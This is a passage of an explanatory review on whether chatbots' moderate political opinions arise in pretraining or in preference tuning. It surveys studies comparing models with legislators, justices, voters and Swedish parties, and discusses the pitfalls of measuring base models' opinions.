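# Do chatbots' moderate opinions come from pretraining data or from preference tuning?

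## What is a moderate chatbot, and where could moderation come from?

A chatbot is a language model, a program that predicts text, which its developers have trained further to answer people's questions. Many of those questions are political. Chatbots tend to answer them in a hedged, mainstream or expert-aligned way, and researchers disagree about which stage of a chatbot's making produces the habit. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no training as an assistant. They then turn it into a chat model through post-training, a shorter course of training on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. Some people hope that moderate chatbots will depolarise their users, and others fear a loss of variety in what people think. (Moderation in this debate is a property of opinions.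 It has nothing to do with removing content from websites.)

One example is whether the law should cap annual rent increases at 5%. GBH (2026), a Boston public broadcaster, reported a poll in which 56% of respondents supported a proposed Massachusetts ballot question for such a cap and 26% opposed it. Economists lean against the idea. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a 5% cap for landlords with more than 50 units. When the Clark Center asked a panel of US economists whether this would make middle-income Americans substantially better off over ten years, 74% disagreed and 2% agreed, weighted by confidence (*Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*).

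A base model may continue this question with a tenants' leaflet, a landlord's letter to a newspaper, or more exam questions, and a second try may produce something entirely different. A chat model will more likely write that caps help sitting tenants, that many economists expect them to shrink the supply of housing, and that the choice depends on what the reader values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the same contrast using the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and dates in two sentences and stops.

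A base model therefore has an opinion distribution rather than a single answer to compare with the chat model's. The distribution is how often the model gives each possible answer when asked many times. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares such distributions by stance. For a question such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", each answer is labelled as support, neutral or oppose with respect to the topic, and the label probabilities are averaged over several answers and many questions. Suppose a base model comes out at 45% support, 10% neutral and 45% oppose, and its chat version at 5%, 90% and 5%. Both are neutral on average, but they would seem very different to a user.

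### Five things people call moderate

Each invented model below answers a question on rent and a question on immigration four times each. The scores run from 1, a far-left policy (freeze all rents, open the borders), through 4, a compromise, to 7, a far-right policy (abolish all rent regulation, halt immigration). A 6 on rent means no new cap, which in this example is the economists' consensus.

| Invented model | Four answers on rent | Four answers on immigration | Average | Widest gap within a question | Moderate in what sense? |
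|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | Central average, narrow spread |
| Birch | 1, 7, 1, 7 | 7, 1, 7, 1 | 4 | 6 | Central average only |
| Cedar | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 0 | Strong positions that cancel out, narrow spread |
| Elm | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 0 | Expert consensus on rent, narrow spread |
| Fir | No position | No position | None | None | Hedged answers |

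The chatbots Ash, Birch and Cedar all average 4, but only Ash proposes centrist policies. Birch swings between extremes on the same question. Cedar is firmly left-wing on rent and firmly right-wing on immigration, which average out to 4.

Political scientists have seen Cedar's pattern in voters. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) imagines a voter who wants open borders and would also bar gay people from teaching. She gives one liberal and one conservative survey answer, which puts her in the middle of the usual left-right scale. A legislator with mildly conservative views on both subjects gives two conservative answers and scores as an extreme conservative. The scale measures how consistently each person takes one side, not how extreme their views are.

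Researchers still dispute how many apparently moderate voters resemble Ash and how many resemble Cedar. *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025) criticises a statistical model that placed most voters on a single left-right line and treated those near the middle as centrists. The model had a separate category for people with genuine but non-ideological views, but it allowed for only one shared pattern of opinion. The model tended to place voters with any other mixture of views on the line by default, and many of them then looked like centrists. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies the problem to chatbots and lists three ways to be moderate: holding no opinions, holding mostly moderate ones, or holding strong ones that offset each other. An overall score cannot distinguish among the three, though scores for each issue can at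 least reveal strong opinions that offset each other.

A narrow spread is another separate property, since Cedar and Elm are as narrow as Ash but not centrist. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use the term default collapse for a model whose answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt asks for none in particular. They distinguish it from steerability, the ability to express a given perspective faithfully on instruction. Neither implies the other, so the table doesn't show whether Cedar could still argue well for free-market rents if a user asked it to.

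Fir's hedging is the sense of "moderate" closest to everyday complaints about chatbots, and the one researchers code least consistently. The neutral label in Bhatia and colleagues' scheme covers both an answer that sets out two sides and an answer that declines to discuss the matter. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) treats refusal, avoidance (a reply that doesn't directly address the question) and reasonable pluralism (presenting several defensible views) as different techniques. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts a refusal without a valid reason as political bias, along with one-sided coverage and opinions that the model presents as its own. If Fir refused without a valid reason, Bhatia and colleagues' scheme would therefore label the answer neutral, while OpenAI's would label it biased.

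*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) judges an answer by its readers' approval rather than by its text, and counts it as neutral when people on both sides approve of it. A reply that gives each side one paragraph can fail this test if one side finds its paragraph weak. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it presupposes a neutral point that nobody has satisfactorily defined. They instead describe patterns of expressed positions, which seems safer for comparing models.

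Agreeing with experts can conflict with these other kinds of moderation. On rent, it moves Elm away from the centre of the scale and puts it at odds with the majority in the Massachusetts poll, so "mainstream" could describe either side. The economists also judged the effects of a cap, which does not settle whether to adopt one. Someone may accept that fewer flats will come onto the market and still want to protect existing tenants. An answer such as "most economists expect a cap to reduce supply" is also hard to classify. The 2023 analysis *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* counted answers that reported the views of third parties, such as scientists or economists, as refusals to give an opinion, but another coder could reasonably call them expert-aligned.

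### How developers make a chatbot

Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate model versions from every training stage of its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This makes Olmo 3 a convenient guide to the order of the stages.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. This objective does not reward truth or balance. If the texts about rent caps are divided between tenants' leaflets and landlords' letters, the best predictor reproduces that division and also learns which opening lines indicate a leaflet. Developers also choose which texts the model sees and how often. Ettinger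 and colleagues removed duplicates and repeated the documents they rated more highly, so even a pretrained model reflects a selection from the opinions of people who write things down.

In the next stage, mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from general web text to a smaller, higher-quality mixture with more code, science and reasoning, while the size of each adjustment to the model falls towards zero. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. Filtering for quality might favour encyclopedias and academic prose over polemic, which could moderate the model's opinions before it is trained as an assistant.

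*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and often includes text formatted as instructions and replies. Ettinger and colleagues include such text to prepare the model for post-training. A published base model may therefore have already been trained on many assistant-style answers, so comparing the model before and after post-training can miss part of the effect of assistant-style text.

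Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers that the developer has chosen for a set of prompts. The model still predicts tokens, but they are now the tokens of these answers. Training pushes it to put all its probability on the example answer to each prompt, whatever range of replies it would have given before. If the example answers on political subjects are hedged, the model learns to hedge on those subjects.

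In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two answers and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods balance fitting the preferences against staying close to the starting model. As Lambert explains, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a specific text token by token, while preference tuning works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. Preference tuning could produce moderation without anyone intending it. If raters with opposed politics each mark down answers that contradict their views, a hedged answer will win many comparisons because fewer raters object to it.

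Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A program can't check whether an opinion on rent caps is correct, so any effect of this training on political opinions would have to be indirect.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation with the finished chatbot. It does not change the model's parameters, but it can change the answers a great deal. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* gives the example of Anthropic, whose system prompts have told its models to avoid subjective political questions. The effect of the system prompt is also the easiest to isolate, because researchers can ask the same chat model the same questions with and without the instructions.

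### What each explanation predicts

If a chatbot's position on rent caps comes from pretraining, the base model should already lean that way, and chat models built from it with different post-training recipes should lean the same way. If the position comes from post-training, different recipes should give the same base model different positions, and using the same recipe on different base models should bring their positions closer together.

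A chatbot's lean could still come from pretraining even if its base model shows none. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which post-training draws out and amplifies what the base model already holds, though he thinks this fits light recipes better than the heavy ones behind frontier models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a study of cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), makes a related distinction between the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining and the observed bias in its answers. A latent lean on rent control might likewise appear only once the model has learned to answer questions. The behaviour of several chat models built on one base is therefore better evidence of where a lean comes from than the behaviour of the base alone.

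The rival predictions suggest two experiments. In the first, the researcher takes several copies of one base model, trains each on different example answers or preferences, and asks them all the same questions many times. The training data must differ in how much it favors hedging. If every set of example answers comes from chatbots that already hedge, every copy will hedge too, and hedging that came from post-training will seem to come from the base model.

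The other experiment fixes post-training and varies the corpus. Researchers pretrain models of the same design on different bodies of text, one perhaps richer in partisan writing and another in reference works, and then post-train each with the same recipe. This tests the pretraining explanation more directly, but Itzhak and colleagues call it costly and unrealistic. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to produce the base model and about 9 days to post-train. At that scale, pretraining on four corpora would occupy the cluster for more than six months, while applying four post-training recipes to a single base would take about five weeks. Smaller models would take less time, but the results might not carry over to large ones.

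Either experiment can give different results for different senses of moderation. For example, copies of one base model tuned with different recipes might all keep the base's average position, while the spread of their answers narrowed by very different amounts. In that case pretraining would explain the average position, and post-training would explain how little the answers vary around it.

Itzhak and colleagues propose cross-tuning, which uses existing base models instead of pretraining new ones on different corpora. They fine-tune each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets, then check whether the four resulting models group by base or by dataset. They repeat each run with three random seeds because the results vary somewhat by chance. The two bases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so a grouping by base would point to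 something fixed before fine-tuning but would not show that the text was responsible.

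## How moderate are today's chatbots?

Today's chatbots can look centrist, left-wing or mostly neutral, depending on what researchers ask and which people they compare the chatbots with. In the largest comparison, Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a survey of American voters. They then placed the models' answers on the same scales as those of real legislators, justices and voters.

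Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a member of the House of Representatives, and a short list of permitted answers. The researchers set randomness to its minimum, so the results show one answer per question rather than a distribution of opinions.

### Legislators, justices and voters

| Comparison group | What the models answered | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 bills and resolutions | Across most of the space between the two parties |
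| 16 Supreme Court justices since 2006 | 1,749 cases | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, a few beyond Ketanji Brown Jackson at the liberal end |
| 60,000 respondents to a 2022 survey | 46 policy questions | All on the Democratic side, some to the left of the average strong Democrat |

For Congress, the researchers used a standard method that places two legislators close together when they tend to vote the same way. Democrats and Republicans form two groups with little overlap, and the models are spread across much of the space between them. The researchers also report that the models are liberal on a second dimension, which they link to civil rights. Their description contradicts itself about which end is liberal, so this result deserves less weight.

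The court results depend on the method. A statistical model that puts justices and chatbots on one left-right scale places every chatbot to the left of the moderate conservatives. Counting agreements makes the chatbots look more balanced, because most sided with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates. However, many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly unanimous, and a chatbot that agrees with one side in those cases also agrees with the other.

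Compared with voters, the models look clearly left of centre. Every model has a negative score on the survey scale, where the average strong Democrat scores about -3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. The most conservative models, two Claude models from Anthropic and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE, still scored to the left of the average woman in the survey and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

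The verdict changes so much partly because the comparison groups differ. Few members of Congress fall between the parties, so almost any mixed voting record looks moderate there, whereas many voters hold mixed views. The questions differ too, because survey items state a policy plainly while bill descriptions often give little clue about which party supports the bill. Aldahoul and colleagues think this is why the models' votes scattered. A model that can't infer which party supports a bill will vote with each party some of the time and land between them, regardless of how it would answer a plain question about the policy.

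Individual models also rank differently depending on the comparison group. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models when compared with legislators and among the most conservative when compared with voters. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shifted in the opposite direction. Some extreme positions are probably noise. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, came out as one of the most liberal on bills and court cases, but its votes on bills changed when the researchers shuffled the order of the permitted answers.

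The survey is therefore the best of the three for judging which way the models lean. But it is a poor guide to how they talk, because the prompt asked for a single word of support or opposition and didn't allow hedging.

### Positions on single issues

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the survey answers issue by issue, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. The median voter scores about 0.30. About half of all the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

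Being "more liberal than the average strong Democrat" is less radical than it sounds. Some strong Democrats give conservative answers to individual questions, which pulls the group's average towards the middle. Anyone who always gives the liberal answer will score below 0, even if most Democrats would agree with each answer. On healthcare in 2022, 32 of the 39 models in the table have the same score, -0.21, presumably because they picked the same answers. The questions also permit only two answers, so a model can't express lukewarm support.

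Models' political lean varies by subject. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Some models resemble Cedar, the invented chatbot whose strong positions cancel out. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored -0.46 on immigration and 0.84 on policing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and slightly to the right of strong Republicans on gun control. GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 0 or below on all eight issues in the 2022 survey.

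Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models appear moderate because their strong positions offset each other. That describes Mistral Large fairly well. It is less convincing for the 43 models as a group, which have too few strong positions on the right to offset those on the left. Positions beyond the average strong Democrat outnumber those beyond the average strong Republican by more than fifteen to one.

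These figures also leave out some of the most cautious models. The researchers excluded four models from the issue scores for refusing too often, giving unstable answers or choosing answers based on the order of the options. Refusal rates also depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several models stopped taking positions on most questions. The 33 models that answered at least half the questions under every wording gave answers fairly similar to their original ones.

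### What the inconsistency score measures

To measure how consistently each voter or model takes one side, Aldahoul and colleagues coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as -1, then calculated the variance of the 46 answers. A higher variance is supposed to mean less consistent views. The median voter scored about 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models averaged 0.60. By this measure, the models resemble strong partisans, although the paper's introduction likens them to the median voter.

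The score has a simple interpretation. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Here every square is 1, so if *m* is a respondent's average answer:

variance = 1 − *m*²

If a share *p* of the answers is conservative, then *m* = 2*p* − 1 and the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*). A respondent who always takes the same side scores 0, and one who splits evenly scores 1. The median voter's 0.79 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. The models' 0.60 corresponds to about 82% liberal answers and 18% conservative ones.

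So the variance mostly measures the same lean as the survey scale. It depends on how many answers fall on each side, not on which questions they answer. Suppose one voter gives twelve conservative answers, all about guns and policing, and another gives twelve scattered at random over the survey. Both will have the same variance, although only the first has a recognisable outlook. A variance of 0.60 therefore shows that the models are about as one-sided as strong partisans, but not that their views are coherent.

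A second measure has much the same problem. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates each respondent's position and how uncertain that estimate is, and they treated a more precise estimate as a sign of inconsistency. But the precision depends heavily on the position itself, because the survey has more informative questions for people near the middle than for people at the ends.

Refusals also make the variance measure hard to interpret, because the score doesn't show how often a chatbot declined to answer. In a supplementary table that applies the measure to base and chat models, Aldahoul and colleagues count only the questions with a valid answer. A chatbot that answered ten of the 46 questions, five each way, and declined the rest would score 1 and look maximally inconsistent. If they had coded each refusal as 0, the same chatbot would have scored about 0.22 and looked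 more consistent than nearly any voter.

The researchers repeated the exercise for Congress and the Court, this time counting how often each model matched the majority of one party or the other. The median variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases. The researchers describe the models as split about evenly between the parties, which is right for the cases, where 0.99 implies a split of about 55 to 45, but not for the bills, where 0.66 implies nearly 80 to 20.

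### Answers without a forced choice

People rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word vote, so Aldahoul and colleagues used real political conversations between US users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, OpenAI's models from 2022 and 2023. They put the user's first political question from each conversation to five newer models. Three other language models labelled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal, and the majority decided the final label. The table gives the results for 883 conversations.

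| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Every model gave mostly neutral answers, and more liberal answers than conservative ones. Together with the survey, this suggests that many chatbots lean left of centre, and that the lean is much easier to see when they must choose an answer than when they can hedge. The percentages are rough, because all three judges agreed on only about half to two-thirds of the answers.

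Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also has a small net lean, but for a different reason from the original GPT answers. It gave more conservative answers than any other model, but also many liberal ones that largely offset them. It leaned conservative on war and military subjects, and was as liberal as the most liberal of the other models on criminal justice and economic systems.

The lean might look different outside the United States, because the political centre varies by country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece, a speech or a social media post. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. The models wrote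 about 148,000 texts in Swedish, which another language model rated on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against. The researchers had not yet finished checking these ratings against those of human coders.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) identifies Grok as the exception, but several of the models in the "middle ground" often did not write balanced texts. With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, Claude on 31, DeepSeek on 11 and Grok on 9. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so for 38.

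No model wrote mostly against any proposal, although the list included leaving the EU, leaving NATO and adopting the euro. It is hard to see this as a set of political views. One example Bruinsma and colleagues give of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already a request for one side. If many of the neutral prompts were like this, the supportive texts reflect the task more than the models' positions. When told which side to argue, the models followed between 83% and 93% of instructions to write in favour and at least 97% of instructions to write against.

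To compare the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, the researchers converted the labels to scores from +2 (in favour) to -2 (against) and averaged them for each proposal. An average near 0 can mean that a model wrote neutral texts or that its texts for and against cancelled out. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok produced 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, for an average of -0.46. None of the texts matched this mild opposition very well. Grok's answers resembled those of Birch, the invented chatbot that swings between extremes on the same question.

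The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the largest in Sweden, were the closest party to all six models. But the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The measure is also biased towards finding moderation. Each party's position on an issue was -2, -1, +1 or +2, never 0. A chatbot that wrote only neutral text would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party held the mildest positions. All the distances that Bruinsma and colleagues measured lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so they fit a chatbot with no politics about as well as one with centrist politics.

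By this measure Grok is also in the middle, almost exactly as far from the Social Democrats as from the Moderates, the main centre-right party. But it differs from the other five models on particular issues. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the others averaged -0.03. Grok also more strongly supported a public ban on burqas and niqabs (+1.36 against +0.54) and life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against +0.36). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links the difference to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

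On average, GPT's scores differed more from those of the other models than Grok's did, because GPT wrote neutral text where the others took a side. Describing the chatbots as "five in the middle and one outside" hides the difference between GPT, which balances its arguments, and chatbots that write one-sided texts in several political directions.

### Keeping existing policies

Chatbots may also be moderate in that they are reluctant to recommend change. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with pairs of policy dilemmas. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair. In the first version, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the tradeoff is the same but the pause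 is already policy. The staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every case once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in total. On average, they supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. A chatbot that weighed only the costs and benefits would have supported new and existing plans equally often.

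This bias has no fixed political direction. If it extends to rent control, a chatbot would tend to advise Massachusetts against adopting a 5% cap and advise a state that already had one to keep it. Researchers who ask about each policy in only one form could mistake this bias for a left-wing or right-wing view.

The bias seems to be widely shared. ScholarPeer reports that only 6.2% of the variation in the answers came from which chatbot was answering, and that two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. This makes a common cause more likely than a decision by one company, though that cause could be similar training text or similar post-training. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) quotes Wynes suggesting that users ask a chatbot to make the case for something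 new.

People prefer the status quo too, so models could have learned this preference from human writing. But *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models were more biased than human participants. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when action might help more people. Unlike the human participants, they also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same choice required a "yes".

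That second habit could explain part of the Waterloo result. In the wind turbine example, answering "no" preserves the status quo whether the question is about introducing the pause or repealing it. A chatbot that simply favoured the word "no" would therefore appear to favour existing policies.

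## Can a base model's opinions be measured?

A base model is hard to question because it may continue the text instead of answering. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) told models to respond with "yes" or "no" and looked at the ten most likely next tokens. For the base models, these ten usually included neither word.

To get an opinion from a base model, researchers have to write a prompt that an answer would naturally continue. The wording, layout or order of the options can then determine the answer, and answers produced that way tend to average near the middle of a political scale. If the chat version of the same model responds to the content of the questions, post-training will seem to have given a centrist model a political lean, even though the base model had no measurable position.

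### Why guessing looks centrist

Suppose a base model flips a coin to answer the 46 two-way questions in the voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used. With conservative answers counted as +1 and liberal ones as -1, its average answer, or lean, has an expected value of 0. Each answer has a variance of 1, so the average of 46 independent answers has a variance of 1/46, which gives:

standard error = 1/√46 ≈ 0.15

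About 95% of respondents who answered by coin flip would score between -0.29 and +0.29, meaning that 36% to 64% of their answers would be conservative. The median voter in the survey is more one-sided, with a split of about 73 to 27. Asking each question ten times and averaging the answers makes the problem worse, because the standard error falls to about 0.05 and random guessing then looks like a precisely measured centrist position.

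Some base models' answers are hard to distinguish from coin flips by their lean alone. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave conservative answers to 46% of the questions, about half a standard error from an even split. Falcon 3's base version gave conservative answers to 37% of the 41 questions where it had a valid answer, within two standard errors of an even split. Only the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, at 26%, is clearly too one-sided for its answers to be coin flips.

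### Reading the answer labels

The way to question a base model that takes the least compute is to read its next-token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. The researcher writes the question, lists the options as A, B and so on, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher keeps only those of the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If A has 6% and B has 3%, the model counts as two-thirds in favour of A, even though it assigned 91% to other tokens.

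In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. All the models favoured whichever option was labelled A, and the smaller ones did so most strongly. To remove this bias, the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. The spread of people's answers depends on the question. They split about evenly between male and female, for example, but most have not given birth in the past year.

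Averaging over both orders of the options removes a model's preference for a letter, but the result may not reflect any opinion. Suppose a model gives 80% to A whatever the options are. It supports a rent cap with 80% probability when "support" comes first and 20% when it comes second, for an average of 50%.

This undermines an earlier finding about political moderation. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported that base models' opinions were closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in the same surveys, these were the political, income and religious groups whose answers were most evenly spread. A model that spreads its answers evenly will resemble whichever group is most divided, so its closeness to moderates isn't evidence that its opinions are moderate.

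The critique covers one way of asking and tests models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3. It doesn't show that base models have no leanings, since a strong preference for the letter A can hide a weak preference for an answer. Researchers still read label probabilities, with more precautions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), for example, reads them separately for each order of the options and also tries prompts with five solved examples before the question.

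*My Answer is C* (2024) documents a different problem with chat models, whose first-token probabilities do not match the answers they go on to write. One model, told to give a single letter, began with "Sure!" and gave option C only later in the sentence. Using first-token probabilities to compare a base model with its chat version may therefore misjudge the chat version, and so the difference between the two.

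### Repeating the question and swapping the options

The alternative is to have the model write an answer several times and count the results. Aldahoul and colleagues gave their survey to four base models this way, five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. Mistral Nemo's base version chose the first option every time, so the researchers excluded it. Averaged over both orders, its answers would have supported every policy exactly half the time, making it look perfectly centrist.

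In the other three base models, the most common answer was the same under both orders on more than 85% of questions. If a model answered at random, its most common answer would match on about half of the questions, and rarely on more than two-thirds. So Qwen's near-even split does not come from choosing at random on each question.

Repeating the same prompt is a weak test of whether a model has stable opinions. Llama 3.2 1B, the very small chat model whose votes on bills depended on the order of the options, also took the voter survey. When the prompt stayed the same, its answers had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled the options, the score fell to about 0.

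### Rewording and reversing the statements

Much of the early research on chatbots' politics used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social one. It has no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to force a choice, and only three had checked whether their results were robust in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

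The researchers then ran the test on ten chat models without forcing a choice. Four of the models never picked one of the options, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore removes the hedging, but it didn't always work. Both GPT-4 versions almost never complied, even when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

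Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so their general leaning was more stable than their exact position.

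When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, the majority answer changed on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. All of these changes were from agreement to disagreement. A change of political outlook would probably have produced some changes in the other direction, so part of the difference may be a tendency to agree with statements in multiple-choice questions.

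Reversing a statement exposes that habit. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) wrote two extra versions of each of 89 political statements, a paraphrase and one from the opposite political side. For example, they reversed a statement favouring a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament into one favouring a leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. They combined each version with ten openings and ran every prompt three times on 11 models, some of them base models. Another language model labelled the free-text replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

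The study scores a model by taking the share of its replies that agree with right-wing statements and subtracting the share that disagree, then doing the same for left-wing statements. The final score is the right-wing result minus the left-wing result, divided by two, and ranges from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything gets +1 on both sets, so its final score is 0. This avoids classing it as extreme, but gives it the same score as a model that answers at random or a chatbot that always stays neutral. Readers also need to know how often a model agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

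Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of the replies because the labelling model was not confident enough about them. Rambling or evasive text is probably harder to label, so discarding these replies may have made the models' opinions look firmer than they were.

Some research has replaced forced choices with such free-text answers, and Aldahoul and colleagues went further by giving models questions that real users had asked. Röttger and colleagues had recommended tests that match how people use a model, and claims limited to the setting tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the Political Compass Test, on the grounds that a fixed format is consistent and practical for large comparisons. Closed questions have a further advantage for base models, which may not answer a user's question at all.

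### Supplying answered questions

Haller and colleagues designed a method that works on base and chat models alike. They took the answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament to a voting-advice questionnaire. The prompt shows the model 60 policy questions with one politician's answers, then a further statement, such as that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. After 60 examples, "yes" or "no" is the obvious continuation. The researchers repeat this for each politician, which stops any one set of examples from deciding the result, and calculate:

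bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who said "yes"

A positive score means the model overestimates agreement with the statement. If 30% of the politicians agree and the model predicts 51% on average, the bias is +21 percentage points.

The examples made the scores less sensitive to wording. Across 50 paraphrases of each statement, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version had a standard deviation of 23 points without examples and 16 with them. The base version gave no usable answers without examples, and with them its standard deviation was about 5 points.

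A stable score can still be meaningless. The base version of OLMo 7B predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases, which covered seven statements and many politicians. This made it the most stable model in the study, because its prediction never changed when a statement was paraphrased. It stopped always predicting "no" when the researchers shortened the list of examples in the prompt. Haller and colleagues also found that examples with random answers made base models almost as stable as examples with the politicians' real answers did, so most of the improvement in stability seems to come from showing the model the format. The last example had a particularly strong influence on the prediction.

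A low bias score can mislead too. The politicians were split almost evenly on four of the seven statements, so a model that ignored the questions and always gave "yes" a probability of 50% would be nearly unbiased on those four. Its average absolute bias over all seven would be about 11.6 points. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 9.2 and the chat version 9.4, which is only slightly better.

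### Telling a centrist from a guesser

The table shows how five invented models would do on a survey in which "support" is the conservative answer to half the questions. All five have an average lean of about 0 once the researcher has asked each question with the options in both orders.

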